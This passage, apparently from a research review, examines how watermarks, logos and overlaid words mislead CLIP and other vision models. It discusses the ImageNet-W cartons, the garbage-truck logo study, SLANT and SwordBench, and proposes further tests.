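Wrong "carton" predictions explain little of CLIP's overall loss of accuracy. With the text added, the LAION-trained L/14 model gives "carton" a mean probability of about 0.08%. If a top prediction has a probability of at least 30%, "carton" can be the top prediction on no more than 0.27% of the images. The model's accuracy falls by 4.9 points, so "carton" can account for at most about a twentieth of that loss. Most of the rest could be due to the text covering part of the picture.

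The effect on the cartons is larger but uncertain. A gap of +12 is six of the 50 photographs. Li and colleagues report only the net change, but how likely it is to occur by chance depends on how many photographs changed in each direction. If six became correct and none became wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in 32. If nine became correct and three became wrong, it would occur about one time in seven. All four CLIP models gained six to eight cartons, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they classified the same photographs, so their results are not independent.

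Two models can have the same Carton Gap even when their carton probabilities rise by different amounts. OpenAI's L/14 model and its LAION-trained counterpart each recognised six more cartons, but the average carton probability rose by 1.75 points for the first and 13.76 for the second. If the first model's whole rise came from those six photographs, each would have gained about 15 points, so the text probably changed only a few close decisions. On ImageNetV2, neither model recognised any more cartons, while the H/14 and G/14 models recognised three and two more, respectively.

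Both sets of results could fit a weaker version of the LAION explanation. Owners put Chinese text on web pictures of all kinds of goods, so in a general collection it may indicate a product photograph, not a carton in particular. This wouldn't change how a model classifies a goldfish, but it might favour the box when a picture could show either a cradle or a cardboard box. Alternatively, the added text may make a plain box look like a printed one. English text would then have a similar effect, but Li and colleagues tested other languages only on ResNet-50.

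A simple test of the LAION explanation would be to give CLIP pictures of Chinese text on a plain background and measure their similarity to each class name. If "carton" ranked no higher than "broom" or "apron", CLIP would not specifically associate such text with cartons.

### A copyright tag on garbage trucks

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested CLIP with the logo on ImageNet's garbage truck photographs. They call such logos copyright tags in their supplement. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

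They began with the similarity between two pictures, which requires no class labels. Their method, BiLRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs of pictures. It computes a relevance map of each output neuron for both pictures and multiplies the results:

relevance of a pair of regions = Σ R(k, region in picture 1) × R(k, region in picture 2)

where the sum runs over the output neurons k. Suppose a single neuron has a value of 4 on one truck picture, 3 from the logo and 1 from the truck, and a value of 2 on another, 1.5 from the logo and 0.5 from the truck. The similarity is 4 × 2 = 8. The two logos contribute 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 of this, the two trucks contribute 0.5, and the mixed pairs contribute the remaining 3.

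CLIP's similarity score for two garbage truck photographs depended heavily on the logo, while the scores from SimCLR and Barlow Twins depended on the truck. Both of those models are trained without captions to produce similar outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture.

Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each model's output to distinguish eight kinds of truck and van. They tested each classifier on 400 photographs, first unaltered and then with a logo inserted into each photograph.

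| Model | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy with a logo on every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with ImageNet labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

All four use versions of ResNet-50, so model size cannot explain the difference. CLIP's loss of 4.5 points amounts to 18 photographs. More tellingly, 43 of its 78 errors on the marked photographs (55.1%) were "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for each of the other models. This is much clearer evidence of a link between a mark and a class than CLIP's zero-shot results on cartons.

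The link between the logo and "garbage truck" probably came from ImageNet, because the linear classifier learned which features go with that class from ImageNet's labelled photographs. CLIP made the logo easy to detect. When Kauffmann and colleagues plotted CLIP's outputs for trucks with and without an inserted logo, the two groups formed separate clusters, which did not happen with the other three models.

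They attribute CLIP's sensitivity mainly to its training task, since text in a picture often helps to match it with its caption. Li and colleagues instead emphasise the marked pictures in the training data. The truck experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other models. Training two networks on the same pictures, one with captions and one without, would separate the effect of the task from that of the data.

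CLIP's response to the logo was fairly easy to remove. Kauffmann and colleagues ranked the channels of an early layer by how strongly they responded to text, then switched off the most responsive ones. With five switched off, accuracy was 85.2% on the original photographs and 85.0% on the marked ones. With 20 switched off, it was 81.2% on both, so the logo no longer affected accuracy, but the classifier had lost other useful information.

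#### Does zero-shot classification avoid the problem?

Dreyer and colleagues found that zero-shot classification, which matches pictures to class names, was more robust to a dataset's own misleading correlations than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image encoder. This makes sense, since a class name contains no information about which photographs in ImageNet have a logo.

To find out what CLIP relies on, they broke its image output down into a large set of components, of which only 64 are active for any picture. They then estimated how much the similarity to a class name would change without each component:

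contribution = a × (rate of change of the similarity with respect to a)

where a is the component's activation. Among the components with an unexpected influence were many that respond to written words, and larger models had such components too. Zero-shot classification thus avoids shortcuts learned from ImageNet's labels, but CLIP can still respond to text.

Logos can also mislead CLIP. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) collected about 87,000 logos from a web dataset and pasted each one into the top-left corner of photographs. They ranked the logos by how often a model then predicted a chosen ImageNet class, and discarded those that showed the object itself. The remaining logos lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

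This is a search for the worst cases, so it does not show how much an ordinary logo matters. It also does not show that owners had put those logos on pictures of the chosen class. One logo that led CLIP to answer "traffic light" belonged to an education organisation, and Qraitem and colleagues think its colours resembled the lights. CLIP could have confused the two because they look alike, without having learned a shortcut from marked photographs.

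### Misleading words are a different test

*SwordBench*, published in May 2026, provides the most recent results. It compares CLIP with two newer models. Google's SigLIP 2 also learns from pictures and text, while Meta's DINOv2 learns from pictures alone. *SwordBench* reports results for two combinations of photograph and misleading word, with 50 photographs for each.

| Photographs | Word laid over them | Drop for CLIP | Drop for SigLIP 2 | Drop for DINOv2 |
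|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | "husky" | 42 points | 16 points | 0 points |
| Goldfish | "church" | 24 points | 12 points | 0 points |

These effects on CLIP are large, equal to 21 cat images and 12 goldfish images, but they are not typical because the researchers selected the combinations that lowered accuracy most. They also don't measure the effect of an owner's mark.

When "church" is one of the possible answers, a model that has learned to connect written words with their meanings may choose it because the word appears in the image. This can happen even if the model was never trained on a watermarked photograph of a church. An owner's mark, by contrast, can work as a shortcut whatever it spells.

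If scrambling the letters of "church" in a watermark removes its effect, the model was responding to the word, but if random characters in the same style work just as well, it was responding to the look of the mark. The ImageNet-trained networks in *Mark My Words* fit the second pattern, since they responded to random Chinese characters.

SwordBench falls between these cases. Its classifiers learned from photographs overlaid with the correct class name, so they could have learned the shape of "church" as an arbitrary sign for the class. A drop in accuracy shows that a model's output carries enough information about the word for a classifier to use, but not that the model understands the word. Zero-shot classification, with no overlaid words during training, would be a better test of whether the model can read.

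Real marks can also combine both effects. The carton watermarks contain the names of carton factories, so a model that can read Chinese might identify the class from the text itself. ImageNet-W avoids this because its text doesn't suggest cartons. Comparing how a model responds to that text and to a real factory name would show how much reading adds to the watermark's effect.

#### What DINOv2's result means for watermarks

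SwordBench suggests that the words did not affect DINOv2 because it learned without captions. The truck experiment fits this explanation, since the logo had little effect on SimCLR or Barlow Twins, which also learned without captions.

Learning without captions does not protect against every mark, though. MoCo v3 also learns from images alone, but the ResNet-50 pretrained with it had one of the largest Carton Gaps in Li and colleagues' tests. Only the network's last layer was trained on ImageNet's labels, so the pretrained features evidently captured the Chinese characters well enough for that layer to associate them with "carton".

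DINOv2 may have better features than MoCo v3, or the task in SwordBench may have been too easy to expose a problem. The task's ten classes include pizza, tractors and churches, which a good model can tell apart without the text. The two word pairs may also have been the most harmful for CLIP and SigLIP 2 but not for DINOv2. Even if the word caused no errors in 50 photographs, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 6%.

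### What researchers have not yet tested

As of December 2026, no ImageNet-W results appear to have been published for DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, or for multimodal chat models. SigLIP 2 has been tested with misleading English words but apparently not with the Chinese watermark. No one seems to have tested any of these models with the horse tag.

The closest studies of chat models concern other problems. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) found that unrelated text and graphics taken from web datasets can mislead both CLIP and LLaVA, an open chat model that accepts images. As in SLANT, the researchers looked for items that would cause errors. *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (2025) studies visible watermarks on documents. A watermark on a document can cause mistakes just by hiding words the model needs to read,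 so a drop in performance is not evidence of a shortcut.

A chat model asked to describe a watermarked goldfish can mention both the fish and the Chinese text, while a classifier can only choose from 1,000 fixed labels. An ImageNet-W test for chat models should therefore ask for the main object and not count a mention of the text as an error. Photographs of boxes, crates and packets would reveal more than photographs of goldfish, because CLIP's results suggest that the text matters most when "carton" is already a likely answer.

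Such a test also needs more than 50 cartons. Suppose the text corrects the model's prediction for 16% of the photographs and makes a correct prediction wrong for 4%. The net gain is 12 points, the same as for three of the four CLIP models. The 95% margin of error is also about 12 points with 50 photographs, but just under 4 with 500.
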